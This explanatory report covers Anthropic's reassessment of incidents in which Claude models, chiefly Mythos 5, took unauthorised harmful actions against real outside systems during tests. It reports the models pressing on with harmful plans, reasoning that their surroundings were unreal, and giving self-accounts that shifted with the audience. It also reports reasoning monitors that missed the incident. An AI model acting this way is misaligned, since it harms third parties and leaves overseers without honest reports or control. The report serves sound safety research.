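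Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to the models' behaviour. Some training tasks reward a model for cheating, or can't be solved without it. To test the effect, researchers trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, it became more willing than the company's released models to attack outside systems to succeed at a task. This shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in these incidents. Anthropic later looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

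In the later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account. It had concluded from the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and it now says it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the models said. Investigators had since rerun parts of the logs with the evidence changed. In some of these tests, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems.

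At one point in the Mythos 5 reruns, just before the model committed itself to a harmful plan, clearer evidence that its surroundings were real changed what it wrote but not how often it acted. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its surroundings might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45 per cent either way. If the model had been acting because it believed nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. Telling the model bluntly that the system was on the public internet did stop the original plan in every rerun, though in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

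The model's reading of the evidence was also biased. When investigators showed copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It also seemed inclined to continue what it was already doing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

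The reruns suggested that the research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When investigators restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If each set of ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In July, it had judged the model by a single outcome, much as people judge the two drivers with unchecked brakes.

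The setup also strongly affected this model. Its original target shut down partway through the test, so it couldn't finish its task, and it had no instruction allowing it to end a broken task without penalty. When investigators added that instruction, the model ended the task in every rerun within four turns of finding the target gone.

The reruns in these experiments began partway through each log, so the models may have continued misbehaving partly because they had already started. Anthropic also relied on language models to classify many of the results. The comparisons are still better evidence than the models' own accounts, which changed with the audience. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27 per cent when investigators described the question as private.

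Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A letter published by the Office of US Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic on similar grounds, arguing that investigators need evidence other than transcripts because a model can reason its way past its own correct conclusion. The letter also complained that the earliest incident then known, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search missed.

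The setup and the models both caused the harm, by the simple test of whether changing either would have prevented or reduced it. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, and a model that stopped at the first signs of a real target would have done much less harm. Blaming the setup doesn't make the models less responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given it access, so a mistaken connection can't explain that case.

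Improving the model and closing open internet connections together prevents more harm than doing either alone. In Anthropic's simulation of a badly configured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a company mistakenly leaves an internet connection open in 10 tests, and real tests produce harm at the same rates. With the older model, it can expect 8 incidents. Using a newer model would reduce this to 3, closing nine of the ten connections would reduce it to 0.8, and doing both would reduce it to 0.3. The 30 per cent figure is uncertain as an estimate for real tests, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.
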